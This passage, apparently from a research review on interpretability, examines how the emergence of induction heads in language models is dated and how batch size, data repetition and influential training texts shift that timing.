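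The drops at the two checkpoints aren't directly comparable because accuracy on this test differed between them. It must have been above 10 percent at formation, since a removal lowered it by 10 points, but it was only about 4 to 5 percent at the end of training. A 4-point drop at the end is therefore nearly all of the model's remaining accuracy. With accuracy so low, a single random control could vary by several points, so Xu used four to eight. Each model also comes from one training run, and only OLMoE had heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, so the rule about what happens to such heads is based on very few cases.

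Attention sinks also complicate geometric dates. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after the induction heads had formed. A change this large could well affect an LLC curve. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks and the first strong induction heads both appear between Xu's checkpoints at steps 512 and 3,000, so an LLC boundary there could reflect either.

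### Batch size, context size and repetition

The law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted gives another estimate for Pythia. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts that the prefix-matching score starts to rise at about step 400, which is compatible with a first strong induction head appearing between steps 512 and 1,000.

It is much less accurate for the two-layer model with the LLC stages. For batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about step 1,450, well inside LM2, but the prefix-matching scores of that model's induction heads start to rise only after step 8,500. The small vocabulary should, if anything, have made them rise earlier. The model's small size could explain the delay. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size, but their smallest model has 50 million parameters. Pythia-14M, which is also below that range, also has a late rise, starting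 near step 1,200 instead of 400. The two-layer model also lacks MLPs, so size is not the only possible explanation.

Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, which gives some idea of how much the onset varies by chance. The standard deviation across seeds was between 2 and 16 percent of the emergence step. For batches of 128 and a context of 1,024, the closest match to the two-layer model, it was about 5 percent, or some 450 steps for emergence at step 8,500. This estimate may be too low, because their checkpoints at that point are 100 million tokens apart, or about 760 steps. Still, it is about as large as the shift in the end of LM3 when the sampler's settings changed. A comparison across seeds would have to keep those settings fixed, because otherwise a shift caused by the settings could look like a difference between seeds.

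They also varied how often the training text repeats itself by cutting natural text into chunks of 64 tokens and changing the share of chunks that contain a repeated pair of tokens. At 30 percent, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. Repetition would therefore appear to affect timing only if a researcher dated the completion of the rise rather than its onset.

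A second experiment separated two properties of repetition. Frequency, $P_A$, is how often a token appears again in the same sequence. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often such a token is then followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed roughly when

$$P_B > 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form when a tenth of all tokens are repeats, about 37 percent of those repeats must continue as before. If 90 percent are repeats, 16 percent is enough. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency, which makes sense because copying helps only when the earlier continuation is correct. This result covers whether the heads form by the end of training, but doesn't date their formation.

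### Removing and repeating influential data

Chen and colleagues moved the date by changing which texts the model trained on. They first estimated how much each training text $z$ contributes to a chosen head's ability to copy:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f,$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the correct token on artificial copying tasks, $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and all derivatives are with respect to that head's weights only. A positive value means that giving the text more weight should improve copying. The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum, which is as doubtful in the middle of training as it is for the LLC, so the retraining experiments carry more weight than the scores.

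In the four Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters, the researchers ignored or duplicated the texts scored as most influential, at most about 10 percent of the data in the formation period. Ignoring these texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random texts had little effect. The influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of junk characters. In most cases the altered runs eventually reached similar induction scores, so the data mainly changed how quickly the heads formed.

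This is compatible with the finding that repetition does not change the onset, though the two seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues also inserted artificial repetitive texts and compared the scores at one fixed step, where the score in Pythia-14M was 12 percent higher with the inserted texts. Suppose the ordinary score starts to rise at step 1,200 and rises linearly to 0.40 at step 2,000. With the same start and a 12 percent steeper slope, the score passes 0.40 at about step 1,914 and reaches 0.45 at step 2,000. A higher score at a fixed step can therefore come from an earlier start, a faster rise or both.

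Their main date is based on attention, but for Pythia-14M they checked it by ablation. At each checkpoint they set the output of head 3:3 to zero and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. The effect grew over the same interval as the prefix-matching score and responded the same way to the changes in the data. For this one induction head, the attention and ablation dates coincide, on checkpoints much closer together than the public ones. An LLC curve for the same run would be the natural next measurement.

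The periods that Chen and colleagues chose for their analysis also hint that the previous-token head forms before the induction head. In all four models, the previous-token head's period ends first, by 800 steps in the smallest model and by 100 steps in the others. The order is the same in the two-layer language model. However, the periods are rounded to 100 steps, and Chen and colleagues used them to select data, not to date the heads precisely.

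The ICL score changed along with the strength of the induction heads in these experiments. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence but concede that they can't rule out other explanations. An obvious alternative is that repetitive text also teaches other ways of using context. They also saw signs of turnover among the induction heads. In Pythia-160M, changing the data weakened one head by 0.26 while others grew stronger, whereas in Pythia-14M the heads mostly changed together, by no more than about 0.1. In the larger model, a date based on a single head could therefore shift without any change in when the model learned to copy.

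### Several circuits in succession

Copying can be learned in a single phase change, but some tasks take several. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model with an MLP classifier on a task in which the answer never appears in the context. Each sequence shows four labeled items and then a new item. One of three rules assigns the labels, and the model must infer from the examples which rule applies.

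With one head per layer, the model went through three phases. It first ignored the examples and relied on memorized labels, which gave 30 to 40 percent accuracy, about what guessing among three rules would give. It then used the labels in the context but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75 percent. In the last phase, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer attended to the joined pairs. Accuracy then reached 100 percent.

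Minegishi and colleagues date the phase boundaries from behaviour, placing them where accuracy rises by more than 2.5 points within 100 steps. The attention patterns changed at about the same steps. In the last phase, the patterns of both layers rose together, with no sign of the delay seen in the language model between the two halves of the circuit.

With several heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy became much less apparent. Different heads specialized in different circuits in parallel, and their attention patterns still changed abruptly. The circuits can therefore be dated from the attention patterns of individual heads, but not clearly from the accuracy curve. A large language model could likewise have a smooth loss or ICL curve while individual heads change suddenly. Nobody seems to have estimated LLCs for this task, so it is unknown whether a whole-model LLC curve would show separate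 stages or also be smooth.
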